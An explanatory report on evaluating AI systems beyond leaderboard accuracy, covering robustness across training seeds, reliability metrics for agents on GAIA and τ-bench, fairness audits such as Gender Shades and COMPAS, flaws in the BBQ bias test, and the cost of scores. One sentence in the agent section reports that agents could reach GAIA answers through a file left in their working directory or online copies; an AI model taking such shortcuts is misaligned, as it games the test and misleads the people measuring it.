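The clearest evidence that ordinary accuracy can't identify the robust model comes from the ResNet copies, which share their design and training data. They are practically tied on the ordinary test that everyone reports, but on pixelated images the range within two standard deviations of their mean accuracy is about 15% to 25%. None of the correlations between ordinary accuracy and accuracy on the ImageNet-C tasks was distinguishable from zero, so a developer wouldn't gain robustness by picking the copy with the best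 ordinary accuracy.

The copies differ in their answers to individual images as well as in their total scores. Two ResNet copies give different answers for 16% of ordinary ImageNet images and 51% of ObjectNet images.

Medical systems show a similar effect. D'Amour and colleagues made ten versions of a network that detects diabetic eye disease, again changing only random starting values in the final stage of training. The versions varied more on images from a camera type absent from the training data than on the standard test set, and a statistical test suggests that the smaller number of images from that camera type (287 against 3,712) doesn't explain this. They also built 1,000 genetic predictors of eye pressure that did about equally well on British patients. Performance on a British test group was only weakly related to performance on a non-British group (rank correlation 0.135).

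The size of the effect varies a great deal, though. On ObjectNet, the most natural of the image tests, the ResNet copies have a standard deviation of only 0.2 points, while BiT beats ResNet-50 by 26 points, so the choice of network matters far more there than the random seed. Among models that differ widely in ordinary accuracy, the more accurate ones also tend to do better under shift, a pattern researchers call "accuracy on the line". But when models tie on ordinary accuracy, it is almost no help in predicting which will do better under shift, and leaderboards are most often used to choose between such models.

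### The reliability of agents

An agent takes many steps, and a changed condition can disrupt any of them. Rabanser and colleagues tested agents built on 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. They drew on safety practice in fields such as aviation and nuclear power to split reliability into four parts: consistency between runs, robustness, predictability (whether an agent's stated confidence matches its success) and safety (how often and how badly it breaks rules). Twelve metrics cover the four parts.

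The agents worked on two benchmarks. GAIA's questions require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning, and the study used the 165 in its validation set. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service desk, where the agent talks to a customer and changes bookings in a database. An earlier audit had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. For each agent and benchmark they did the following:

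- They ran every task five times. Where a model allowed it, they set its temperature, which controls randomness in the choice of words, to zero.
- They had another model, GPT-4o, write five paraphrases of each instruction in the style of a hurried user, with typos, fragments and abbreviations such as "pls".
- They injected faults, such as timeouts and server errors, into tool calls with a probability of 0.2.
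- They changed the format of the data, for instance by renaming fields or writing 14:00 as 2:00 PM.
- They asked the agent afterwards how confident it was, and had a model look through the record for broken rules.

Outcome consistency measures whether an agent gets the same result each time. If it solves task $t$ in a share $\hat{p}_t$ of the runs, the variance of its results is $\hat{p}_t(1-\hat{p}_t)$, which can be at most 1/4. Dividing by this maximum and subtracting from 1 gives $1-4\hat{p}_t(1-\hat{p}_t) = (2\hat{p}_t-1)^2$. The score is the average over all $T$ tasks:

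$$C_{\text{out}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(2\hat{p}_t-1)^2$$

Suppose a steady agent always solves the same 6 of 10 tasks and fails the other 4. Every $\hat{p}_t$ is 1 or 0, so it scores 1. An erratic agent solves each of the 10 tasks in 60% of runs and scores $(2 \times 0.6 - 1)^2 = 0.04$. Both have 60% accuracy. A company could give the steady agent the six tasks it solves and leave the other four to staff, but it can't divide the work that way with the erratic agent. If runs are independent, the erratic agent has an 8% chance of solving a given task five times in a row.

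Five runs are too few to measure this precisely. By chance, the erratic agent will solve some tasks in four or five of its runs and others in only one or two, which makes it look steadier than it is. Its expected score from five runs is $0.04 + 4(0.6)(0.4)/5 \approx 0.23$. An agent that passed or failed each run by coin toss would average 0.2, so the useful part of the scale starts well above zero.

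The formula in the study's preprint was wrong in the other direction. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the team's results website, explains that the preprint formula used the sample variance, which is larger by a factor of $K/(K-1)$ for $K$ runs. With five runs, any task that did not end the same way every time scored $1 - 1.25 = -0.25$, which the software rounded up to zero. So an agent that succeeded four times out of five scored the same as one that succeeded three times. Four readers noticed the error, and the final version uses the formula above.

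Prompt robustness is the ratio $R$ with a ceiling:

$$R_{\text{prompt}} = \min(1,\ a'/a)$$

Here $a$ is accuracy with the original instructions and $a'$ is accuracy with the paraphrases. An agent whose accuracy drops from 60% to 48% scores 0.8. The ceiling prevents an agent from getting extra credit if it is more accurate with the paraphrases.

### Accuracy rose much, reliability little

Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose steadily but overall reliability improved only slightly. The overall reliability score averages consistency, predictability and robustness, and keeps safety separate. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. According to Princeton University's tracker, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 are no more reliable on GAIA than the models they replaced.

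Princeton University's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* report results for two OpenAI models released four months apart. Accuracy rose from 60.3% for the earlier model to 79.5% for the later one, while outcome consistency rose only from 0.80 to 0.83. Prompt robustness, however, improved from 0.87 to the maximum of 1.

Averaged over the two benchmarks, the 15 agents range from 16.7% to 80.0% in accuracy and from 0.69 to 0.87 in overall reliability. These scales have different units, so the flatter line for reliability is weaker evidence than it appears in the graphs. The six most accurate agents are also the six most reliable, so accuracy is a better guide to the overall reliability score than one would think from the study's headline.

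Part of that link is arithmetic, however. The tracker's predictability score matches the Brier score, which is 1 minus the average squared gap between an agent's confidence and the result (1 for success, 0 for failure). An agent that always reports 90% confidence would score 0.43 if it solved 30% of tasks and 0.83 if it solved 80%, even though it had learned nothing about which tasks it would fail. The tracker's actual scores run from 0.43 to 0.84. A separate metric measures whether an agent is more confident on tasks it solves than on tasks it fails, where 0.5 means no better than guessing. The agents score only 0.54 to 0.75 on this metric, and on GAIA some of the newest models do worse than older ones. The case that reliability lags is therefore probably stronger than the overall score suggests.

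Surprisingly, most agents coped well with broken tools and renamed fields, but several did worse when instructions were reworded, with prompt robustness between 0.76 and 0.96. The results for broken tools may be good partly because the test was mild. In the published outline of the code, the software retries a failed call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of success, before the agent sees an error. If the experiments followed that outline, only about 2% of calls ($0.2 \times 0.7 \times 0.5 \times 0.3$) ended in an error that reached the agent.

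Smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because a larger model has more ways to attempt a task. Agents tend to choose the same kinds of action from run to run but take them in a different order. For example, an airline agent might check a customer's identity before opening the booking in one run and after opening it in another.

A highly consistent agent can still be inaccurate, since an agent that fails a task five times out of five also scores 1 for consistency on it. The least accurate of the 15 agents has an outcome consistency of 0.80, largely for this reason. Mehta (2026), in *Confident and Wrong*, ran four models five times on each of 50 software-repair tasks. On 19 of the tasks, GPT-5 submitted a repair every time and every repair failed the tests. Its five repairs for such a task resembled one another far more than repairs for unrelated tasks did,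 which suggests that it kept misreading the problem in the same way. Rerunning the agent and checking whether its repairs disagreed would not have exposed these errors.

### Does enough capability make reliability redundant?

Rabanser and colleagues argue that raising accuracy does not necessarily make agents reliable. A model that is always right is also always consistent, but agents still fail many realistic tasks, and agents with equal accuracy differ in how predictably they fail.

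An agent with accuracy $a$ has an outcome consistency score of at least $(2a-1)^2$, which it gets if its failures are spread evenly over all tasks.

| Accuracy | Lowest possible outcome consistency |
|---|---|
| 60% | 0.04 |
| 80% | 0.36 |
| 99% | 0.96 |

Consistency is worth measuring at 80% accuracy, the best in the study, because it can still vary widely. At 99% accuracy, it has little room to vary, so measuring it adds little. Robustness would still be worth measuring at that level, because 99% accuracy on the original instructions doesn't guarantee any minimum accuracy on reworded ones.

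Whether 99% would be good enough depends on the job. In *New Paper*, a post on the earlier version of the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan say that unsupervised, high-stakes work needs 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy before reliability stops mattering. At 10,000 requests a day, 99% still means 100 failures a day. A coding assistant can get by with less because a programmer checks its suggestions, and a brainstorming tool should not give the same ideas every time. The three also acknowledge that a straight line through the results would reach perfect reliability in about three years, but they doubt that progress will be linear because they expect the step from 99% to 99.9% to be as hard as the step from 90% to 99%.

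As models become more capable, they should become reliable on easy questions first. Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, reports on Humanity's First Exam, a Google DeepMind test of how often models get easy questions right every time. The top score in December 2026 was 92.4%, so even the leading model did not get every easy question right every time.

The agent study used only two benchmarks, a narrow sample of what agents do. With 26 tasks, the standard error of an 80% score on τ-bench can be as much as eight points. On GAIA, agents could reach the answers through a file left in their working directory or through copies online, and the team had to close these routes for the final version. The study did not test deliberate attacks. It ran the agents at a temperature of zero, which probably makes them look steadier than they would be in products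 that use a higher one. It also used only one scaffold per benchmark. A scaffold that made an agent check its work, or follow a fixed order of steps, might raise its consistency without any change to the model.

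## Fairness across groups of people

A system can work badly for one group of people even under the conditions it was tested in, and the average score may not show it. For example, if a test has 900 cases from people in group A and 100 from people in group B, two systems that each get 100 cases wrong will both score 90%, even if one of them gets every case from group B wrong.

| | Errors in A | Errors in B | Accuracy for A | Accuracy for B | Overall accuracy |
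|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First system | 90 | 10 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Second system | 50 | 50 | 94% | 50% | 90% |

Two systems can tie on a leaderboard even if one of them gets half of the cases for group B wrong. Overall accuracy is a weighted average, $a = \sum_g w_g a_g$, where $a_g$ is the accuracy for group $g$ and $w_g$ is that group's share of the test cases. A group that makes up 1% of the test cannot move the score by more than one percentage point, even if the system gets all of that group's cases wrong.

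Disaggregated evaluation means reporting the metric for each group separately. Worst-group accuracy is then 90% for the first system and 50% for the second.

### Gender Shades

The best-known disaggregated evaluation, *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), tested programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. It first examined two existing face benchmarks and found that people with lighter skin made up 79.6% of IJB-A, a US government collection, and 86.2% of Adience. It then built a more balanced test from the official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, where women hold a large share of the seats. A dermatologist settled each person's type on the Fitzpatrick scale, which doctors use to judge skin-cancer risk, and the study counted the scale's three darkest types as "darker".

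In April and May 2017, they ran the photographs through programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. The table gives the share of each group that each program got wrong.

| Program | Everyone | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

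(The paper labels these figures as 1 minus the positive predictive value, a different quantity that comes up below, but the counts only add up if they are shares of each group.)

All three programs did worst on women with darker skin. A breakdown by skin type alone would have hidden much of this. Face++ got 16.5% of darker faces wrong overall, but its error rate was 34.5% for darker-skinned women and 0.7% for darker-skinned men.

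The overall figures also depend heavily on who is in the test. In IJB-A, 4.4% of the people are darker-skinned women and 59.4% are lighter-skinned men. If IBM's program kept its error rate for each group, its overall error on IJB-A would be about 5% instead of 12.1%.

To check whether worse photographs from the African parliaments could explain the gap in error rates, Buolamwini and Gebru looked separately at South Africa, whose photographs had a resolution comparable to the European ones. The programs still misclassified between 24% and 36% of the darker-skinned South African women. IBM's program made no mistakes on the lighter-skinned women, but there were only about 27 of them. Skin colour may not be the direct cause of the errors, since it could go along with face shapes or hairstyles that were rare in the training data.

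By August 2018 all three companies had released new versions. On the same photographs, the gap between the best and worst group fell from 20.8 to 1.5 percentage points for Microsoft, from about 34 to 3.6 for Face++ and from 34.4 to 16.7 for IBM. Amazon's program, which was not in the first audit, misclassified 31% of darker-skinned women. The improvement shows that the original gaps were not a limit of the technology, though the timing doesn't prove that bad publicity caused the updates. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology also found differences between demographic groups in face recognition, where a program matches a face to an identity.

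### Worst-group accuracy as a benchmark score

Gender Shades audited finished products. WILDS, a collection of datasets that Koh, Sagawa and colleagues published in 2021, uses worst-group accuracy to compare training methods. One of its datasets, CivilComments, holds about 450,000 online comments. Human raters marked whether each was toxic and whether it mentioned any of eight identities, such as female, Muslim or Black. The program has to predict which comments are toxic.

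Each identity gives two groups, toxic and non-toxic comments that mention it, so there are 16 groups in all. The split matters because a filter that flagged every comment mentioning Muslims would score 100% on the toxic ones and 0% on the non-toxic ones, but its average over both could look acceptable if most were toxic.

A network with standard training had an average accuracy of 92.2% and a worst-group accuracy of 56.0%. Group DRO, which concentrates training on whichever group currently has the highest error, raised worst-group accuracy to about 70% and lowered the average to about 90%. Someone who ranks methods by average accuracy would choose standard training, which gains about two points of average accuracy but loses about 14 points of worst-group accuracy.

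Worst-group accuracy also varied much more between repeated training runs, with a standard deviation of 3.6 points compared with 0.1 points for average accuracy. Two runs with the same average accuracy can easily differ by five points or more in worst-group accuracy, so a single run is weak evidence that one method is fairer than another.

Taking the lowest of many group scores also exaggerates the differences between groups when each group has few test cases. Suppose a system has a true accuracy of 90% for each of 16 groups, and the test has 100 cases per group. Each group's score has a standard error of three percentage points, and the lowest of the 16 scores will average about 85% by chance alone.

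### Definitions of fairness that conflict

Accuracy counts all mistakes equally, but the kind of mistake matters in decisions about people. For example, if a program flags defendants as likely to commit another crime, a wrong flag could keep someone in jail who would not have reoffended, and a missed one could free someone who goes on to hurt another person. Researchers have proposed many definitions of fairness for such decisions, and most belong to one of the families in this table.

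| Definition | What has to be equal for all groups |
|---|---|
| Demographic parity | The share of people the program flags |
| Equal error rates | The false-positive rate (FPR), the share flagged among people who do not reoffend, and the false-negative rate (FNR), the share missed among people who do |
| Equal predictive value | The positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged people who do reoffend |

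All of these sound reasonable, but a program usually can't satisfy them together. Let $p$ be the base rate, the share of a group that reoffends. In a group of $n$ people, $np$ reoffend, and the program correctly flags $np(1-\text{FNR})$ of them. For every correct flag there are $(1-\text{PPV})/\text{PPV}$ wrong ones. Dividing the number of wrong flags by the $n(1-p)$ people who do not reoffend gives

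$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}\cdot(1-\text{FNR})$$

The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova used this identity in 2017 to explain why fairness criteria conflict. If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR but different base rates, their false-positive rates must differ. The following results are for 1,000 people in each group, with a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.2.

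| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Correct flags | 400 | 160 |
| Wrong flags | 100 | 40 |
| False-positive rate | 100/500 = 20% | 40/800 = 5% |
| Share flagged | 50% | 20% |

Among people who would not reoffend, the program flags four times as large a share in A as in B. Flagging 120 more of B's members who would not reoffend would raise B's rate to A's, but then only half of B's flags would be right. Lowering A's rate to 5% while keeping the PPV at 0.8 would let the program catch only 100 of A's 500 reoffenders. Flagging half of B to achieve demographic parity also has a drawback, because at most 200 of the 500 people flagged would reoffend.

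A program can have equal error rates and equal predictive value across groups if the groups have the same base rate or the program makes no mistakes. Even a perfect program violates demographic parity when base rates differ.

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a program that US courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending, had rated 45% of Black defendants who did not reoffend as higher risk, against 23% of white defendants who did not reoffend. The developer replied that the scores were equally predictive for both groups. Both claims can be true when the groups reoffend at different rates, as Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues (2026) explain in *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment*.

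ProPublica's figures are roughly consistent with this. About 51% of the Black defendants and 39% of the white ones reoffended within two years, and the PPV was similar, at 63% and 59%. But different base rates explain only part of the gap in false-positive rates. COMPAS also missed 28% of Black reoffenders and 48% of white ones. If it had missed the same share of both, the formula implies that the false-positive rate for Black defendants would have been about 1.4 times the rate for white defendants, rather than the actual 1.9 times. The base rates are also questionable, because they count new arrests and so reflect where the police were looking.

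Someone still has to choose a definition of fairness before a leaderboard can report it, and the right choice depends on the decision being made. Grazioso and colleagues give the example of a disease that is more common in one sex. Doctors would not want a program to diagnose it equally often in men and women, so equal error rates or predictive values make more sense. From December 2027, the EU's AI Act will require makers of many high-risk systems to check their data for bias, but it doesn't specify how to measure that bias.

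### Decisions with more than two outcomes

The definitions above assume a yes-or-no decision, but hospitals sort patients into several levels of urgency and banks sort borrowers into credit tiers. Analysts often compare each outcome with all the others combined, for example "ward" against "anything else". Grazioso and colleagues argue that this approach can hide differences between groups, and report that it distorts fairness measurements in their experiments.

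An invented example shows how complete the loss can be. A hospital program sends patients home, to a ward or to intensive care. In each group of people, 100 patients need each destination, and the program sends 10 of every 100 to the wrong one.

| What the patient needs | Where the 10 mistakes go in group A | Where the 10 mistakes go in group B |
|---|---|---|
| Home | Intensive care | Ward |
| Ward | Home | Intensive care |
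| Intensive care | Ward | Home |

In both groups, when each outcome is compared with the rest, the program misses 10 of the 100 patients who need that outcome and wrongly assigns it to 10 of the other 200. All the yes-or-no fairness measures are therefore equal, but the program sends critically ill patients home only in group B. Grazioso and colleagues propose comparing each kind of mistake separately, which would reveal this difference. However, it would require estimating six mistake rates per group instead of two, many of them from a handful of cases.

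### Does the most common bias test measure bias?

Language models answer open questions and don't usually sort people into categories, so developers often test them for bias with specially written questions. The most common set is *BBQ* (2021), short for Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, which has 58,492 examples built around known stereotypes. In a typical example, the model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together and is asked who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. Other versions of the questions include enough information to answer them.

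A model that picks John may be relying on a stereotype, or it may just be bad at detecting when a question lacks the information needed to answer it. A model with strong stereotypes can also get full marks if it is good at detecting such questions.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tested this with 53 models and dozens of benchmarks. BBQ did badly on discriminant validity, because its accuracy ranking correlated more strongly with rankings from reasoning tests than with those from other bias tests (an average difference of 0.15, 95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). The result held separately for models from before and after October 2024. *BenchMIRT* (2026), from the research institute Ai2, found a similar pattern in 100 models with a different method. BBQ scores had a correlation of 0.85 with general reasoning and −0.06 with safety.

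The correlation with safety is less damaging to BBQ than it looks, because most of Ai2's safety tests check whether a model refuses harmful requests, which has little to do with stereotypes. Desai and colleagues also acknowledge that general ability may drive scores on many benchmarks. More capable models could really be less biased, in which case the correlation with reasoning would not indicate a flaw in BBQ.

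Deng, Arif and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *One Example Is Enough to Pass Fairness Benchmarks*. They put one worked BBQ question into the prompt of a version of Qwen 2.5 7B, a small Chinese model, that had not been trained on how to respond to users. Its accuracy rose from 79.9% to 99.0%, above the 96.1% of the version with that training. The example did not change the model's weights, so any stereotypes in them remained. The gain apparently came from the example showing that "not enough information" is the right answer when the text doesn't single anyone out.

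Part of the gain may have come from learning the required answer format. Another model in the experiment, Mistral 7B, scored 0% without the example, far below the 33% expected from guessing among three options. Learning the format is less likely to explain the result for Qwen, which could already answer most questions correctly.

BBQ has a second score that is meant to separate bias from ability. *PakBBQ* (2025), a version of the test for Pakistan, gives the formula for questions with too little information:

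$$s = (1-\text{accuracy})\left(2\,\frac{n_{\text{biased}}}{n_{\text{named}}} - 1\right)$$

Here $n_{\text{named}}$ counts the answers that name someone and $n_{\text{biased}}$ counts those that fit the stereotype. Suppose a model is 80% accurate and three quarters of its answers that name someone fit the stereotype. Its score is $0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.1$. An equally accurate model whose mistakes split evenly would score 0, so the formula can distinguish between them. But a model with 99% accuracy and the same share of stereotyped answers among those that name someone scores only 0.005. The score is small when bias rarely affects the answers. That is reasonable for BBQ's own questions, but it makes the score weak evidence of bias on tasks where "not enough information" isn't an option.

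This matters because, according to Desai and colleagues, BBQ accuracy was the only bias benchmark in the releases of OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6.

DecodingTrust-Fair, another bias test, asks a model to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year from details such as sex, race and education, and scores the model by demographic parity. Because real incomes differ between groups, a model that predicts them accurately gets a worse score. Desai and colleagues found that models with more knowledge tend to do worse on this test. That is a flaw if the purpose is to estimate incomes, as a statistician would, but a lender might want parity instead.

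Bias tests also disagree about which models are most biased. In the same study, a model's rank for gender bias on one benchmark predicted its rank for racial bias on that benchmark better than it predicted its rank for gender bias on another. Tang (2026), in *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores*, reports that prompt wording choices unrelated to fairness account for most of the variation in scores and can reverse conclusions about bias. On Ai2's *FairStress*, a benchmark from October 2026, models defended and explained their decisions differently for different demographic groups even where the decisions seemed even-handed.

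### Missing and disputed group labels

Disaggregated evaluation is hard in practice because it requires knowing who belongs to which group. Companies often have no record of their users' race or health, and European data protection law treats both as especially sensitive. The categories are also disputed. Buolamwini and Gebru avoided racial labels because these differ from country to country and people in one racial category can have very different skin tones. They had to use a binary label for sex because the companies' programs offered only two answers, and they assigned it from names, titles and appearance. Their study therefore can't show how the programs treated transgender people.

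Leaving out group labels doesn't make a system fair. Other data, such as a postcode, can stand in for race, as Grazioso and colleagues note, and without labels nobody can measure the effect. Only the test needs labels, so volunteers can provide them and no customer's race has to be recorded. With 400 volunteers from a group, the standard error of an accuracy near 90% is 1.5 percentage points, which is small enough to detect gaps like those in Gender Shades.

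Researchers need many more volunteers to examine groups defined by several traits, such as older Black women, and Grazioso and colleagues warn that many such groups are too small for reliable estimates. One remedy is to give a gap between groups less weight when one of them is small. This avoids false alarms but gives the least protection to the smallest minorities.

Some researchers instead infer the labels, for instance from people's names. Mistakes in the labels tend to make a gap between groups look smaller. Suppose two groups are equally large, with true accuracies of 94% and 50%, and a fifth of the labels in each are wrong for reasons unrelated to the system's errors. The measured accuracies would be about 85% and 59%, so a gap of 44 points would look like 26. If wrong labels are more common among people the system gets wrong, the measured gap could be too large or too small.

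It is even possible to set a limit on the damage with no labels at all. If a system's overall accuracy is $a$ and a group makes up a share $w$ of the test, the worst case is that every error falls on that group. Its accuracy is then at least

$$1 - \frac{1-a}{w}$$

or zero if this is negative. At 99% overall accuracy, no group that makes up a tenth of the test can have an accuracy below 90%, however one draws the groups. At 90% the same formula guarantees nothing for a group of that size, and only labels can reveal whether the system works for its members.

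## Efficiency and the cost of a score

Efficiency is how much time, computation, energy or money a system needs to reach a given performance. Most leaderboards do not account for it. *Utility is in the Eye of the User* (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2020) points out that a ranking by accuracy leaves out the cost of making predictions, so a model can come first even if hardly anyone can afford to run it.

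### Five measures of cost

| Measure | In training | In use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters (the network's weights) | Part of the memory that training needs | Memory needed to hold the model | Poor guide to speed |
| Arithmetic operations | Total for the whole run | Number per image or per word | Ignores the time a chip spends fetching data |
| Delay | Days until training ends | Seconds until an answer arrives | Depends on hardware and software |
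| Energy | Kilowatt-hours for the run | Watt-hours per answer | Depends on hardware and software |
| Money | Rent or purchase of chips | Price per task | Changes whenever prices do |

Delay in use differs from throughput, the number of cases a system handles per second. If a chip processes 100 images together in one second, its throughput is 100 images per second, but each user waits a full second.

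Whether training or use matters more depends on how often people run the system. *The Efficiency Misnomer* (Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues, 2021) cites estimates from Nvidia and Amazon that use accounts for 80% to 90% of machine-learning computation. If preparing a system costs $F$ and each task costs $v$, then $n$ tasks cost $F + nv$ in total, so spending more on preparation can lower the total if it reduces $v$ and $n is large enough. In *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) searched for shorter prompts for an agent that finds documents in Wikipedia. The shorter prompts cut the cost per task by 53% with one model and 41% with another, at similar accuracy, and the savings covered the cost of the search after about 1,350 tasks.

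### Why the measures disagree

Dehghani and colleagues show that two measures of efficiency can rank the same models in opposite orders. Their clearest example is the Vision Transformer, a network that cuts a picture into square patches and processes them together. The four versions below differ only in patch size.

| Patch size (pixels) | Parameters | Operations per image | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
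| 8 × 8 | 86.5 million | 78.5 billion | 7.17 ms |
| 16 × 16 | 86.6 million | 17.6 billion | 1.30 ms |
| 32 × 32 | 88.2 million | 4.4 billion | 0.39 ms |
| 64 × 64 | 95.3 million | 0.9 billion | 0.11 ms |

The version with the most parameters is also the fastest, by a factor of 65 over the one with the fewest. Large patches mean fewer of them, and every patch has to go through all the layers, so the network does much less work. But the first layer turns each patch into 768 numbers, which takes $n \times n \times 3 \times 768$ weights for patches $n$ pixels wide. That is about 147,000 weights for the smallest patches and 9.4 million for the largest. (The comparison leaves out accuracy. Small patches preserve more detail, so the slow versions may still be worth their cost.)

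A network that reuses the same weights in several layers has few parameters but does as much arithmetic as one that doesn't. A mixture-of-experts network has a huge number of parameters but uses only a small part of them for each input. The number of operations can also be a misleading guide to speed, because a chip can do thousands of operations at once only if none of them depends on another's result. *The Framework Tax* (2023) reports that parameter and operation counts often fail to predict actual speed.

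A developer can choose a measure of cost that makes a model look cheap, even if every published figure is true. Kapoor and colleagues describe a chart from the French company Mistral that used the number of active parameters to measure cost. The chart showed Mistral's Mixtral 8x7B costing about the same as Meta's Llama 2 13B, but in June 2024 one provider charged twice as much for Mixtral as for the Llama model.

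### Green AI

Schwartz, Dodge and colleagues (2019) argue in *Green AI* that ranking by accuracy alone rewards researchers for using large amounts of computation to achieve small gains.

1. Researchers compete mainly on accuracy. In a sample of 60 papers from three leading conferences, between 75% and 90% of the papers at each conference aimed to improve accuracy or something similar.
2. More computation usually raises accuracy, whether it goes into a larger model, more training data or more tuning.
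3. The gains shrink. Equal steps in accuracy require multiplying the computation each time.
4. Competition on accuracy therefore drives costs up steeply. The computation behind the largest training runs grew about 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018.
5. High costs increase carbon emissions and shut out researchers without large budgets.
6. So papers should report what their results cost, and reviewers should give credit for efficiency as well as accuracy.

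The second premise rests on a simple formula for the cost of a result $R$:

$$\text{Cost}(R) \propto E \cdot D \cdot H$$

$E$ is the computation needed to process one example, $D$ is the size of the training set and $H$ is the number of tuning experiments. Doubling all three multiplies the total computation by eight. $H$ is easy to overlook because it can't be determined from the finished model. Google researchers trained over 12,800 networks in one search for a better design. If each had required the same amount of computation, the winning network would account for less than 0.01% of the total.

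For the third premise, Schwartz and colleagues compare two image networks, ResNet and the newer ResNeXt. ResNeXt needs almost 35% more operations and gains only 0.5 points of accuracy. This probably understates the benefit of the extra computation, because a small gain on a leaderboard can come with a larger gain in something the leaderboard doesn't measure. In the corruption tests described earlier, ResNeXt-50 made noticeably fewer errors on damaged images than ResNet-50, although their accuracy on clean images differed by only one point.

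The complaint about diminishing returns still applies to some recent models. *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much*, an article in The Decoder, reports that Claude Fable 5, a 2026 model, scored 5.7% higher than its predecessor on a general index, at more than double the cost.

One reply is that results requiring a lot of computing show what is possible, and others then find ways to match them with less. Schwartz and colleagues concede much of this. They call such research valuable and note that AlphaGo, a Go-playing program that once needed 1,920 ordinary processors and 280 graphics chips for a single game, later became far more efficient. Language models have also become more efficient. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky cite DistilBERT, a version of Google's BERT that is 40% smaller and 60% faster but keeps 97% of its language ability.

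The reply argues well against limiting expensive research, but *Green AI* proposes only that the cost be reported next to the accuracy, and the reply gives no reason to leave it out. Without cost figures, nobody could tell which expensive results had since become cheap. Examples such as AlphaGo are also selected from the successes.

The proposal's weaker part is its choice of measure. Schwartz and colleagues recommend counting operations because the count is the same on any hardware and closely tracks running time. But Dehghani and colleagues found that efficiency measures mostly agree among variants of one design and often diverge between designs, and researchers most need a fair measure when they compare different designs.

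### The Pareto frontier

Suppose three systems attempt the same 100 tasks.

| System | Accuracy | Cost of 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | $10 |
| B | 78% | $1 |
| C | 76% | $3 |

B dominates C because it is more accurate and cheaper, so nobody who cares only about accuracy and cost should choose C. Neither A nor B dominates the other. They form the Pareto frontier, the set of systems that no other system beats on one measure without losing on another.

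The frontier rules out bad choices, but the best choice among the remaining systems depends on the buyer. A solves two more tasks than B for an extra $9, so it is the better buy only if each additional solution is worth more than $4.50. A company with a budget of $5 has to choose B, and one that needs a score of at least 79% has to choose A.

The company could also divide its tasks at random between A and B. Sending a quarter of them to A gives an expected accuracy of 78.5% at an expected cost of $3.25. A fourth system with 78.5% accuracy at $6 would therefore be a poor choice, even though neither A nor B alone dominates it. Kapoor and colleagues account for such mixtures when they draw their frontiers.

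### Simple baselines that retry

Language models give somewhat different answers each time, so an agent can raise its accuracy by trying again. Kapoor and colleagues tested how much of the success of elaborate coding agents came from retrying. They used a version of HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short programming problems, in which every problem comes with example tests. Three published agents, LDB, LATS and Reflexion, run their code on tests and then debug it, explore alternatives or reflect on what went wrong.

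The researchers compared them with baselines that do none of this. "Retry" calls the model up to five times, stopping when its code passes the example tests. "Warming" does the same but gradually raises the temperature, so that later attempts vary more. "Escalation" starts with a cheap model and moves to a more expensive one after each failure. The final code counts as correct if it passes a set of hidden tests.

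| Agent | Accuracy (mean of five runs) | Cost of 164 problems |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, one attempt | 73.9% | $0.05 |
| Escalation | 85.0% | $0.27 |
| GPT-4, one attempt | 89.6% | $1.93 |
| Warming with GPT-4 | 93.2% | $2.45 |
| Reflexion with GPT-4 | 87.8% | $3.90 |
| LDB with GPT-4 | 93.3% | $6.36 |
| LATS with GPT-4 | 88.0% | $134.50 |

Warming matches the best elaborate agent at well under half the cost. LATS cost 70 times as much as a single attempt by GPT-4 and was no more accurate. On a leaderboard that reports only accuracy, LDB's lead over plain GPT-4 would appear to come from its debugging, but simply asking again gives the same improvement. This is why Kapoor and colleagues want researchers to control for cost even if they are interested only in new ideas and don't mind the expense.

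Retrying has limits. If $k$ attempts were independent and a perfect check picked out the right one, accuracy would rise from $p$ to $1-(1-p)^k$. GPT-4 would then reach 99.999% after five attempts, but plain retrying reached only 92.0%. A model that fails a problem once tends to fail it again, and its code can pass the example tests but fail the hidden ones. Many real tasks also have no tests. Kapoor and colleagues accept that planning and debugging may help more on problems harder than HumanEval's.

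### The same model at different settings

Current models let users choose how much the model reasons before it answers, so one model can have several scores. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models, ran Claude Fable 5.1 at five effort settings. Between the lowest and highest settings, the model's score on the company's index rose from 58 to 66, and the amount of text it generated rose 11-fold. Moving from the second-highest setting to the highest raised the score from 65 to 66 and the cost per task from $2.72 to $3.76.

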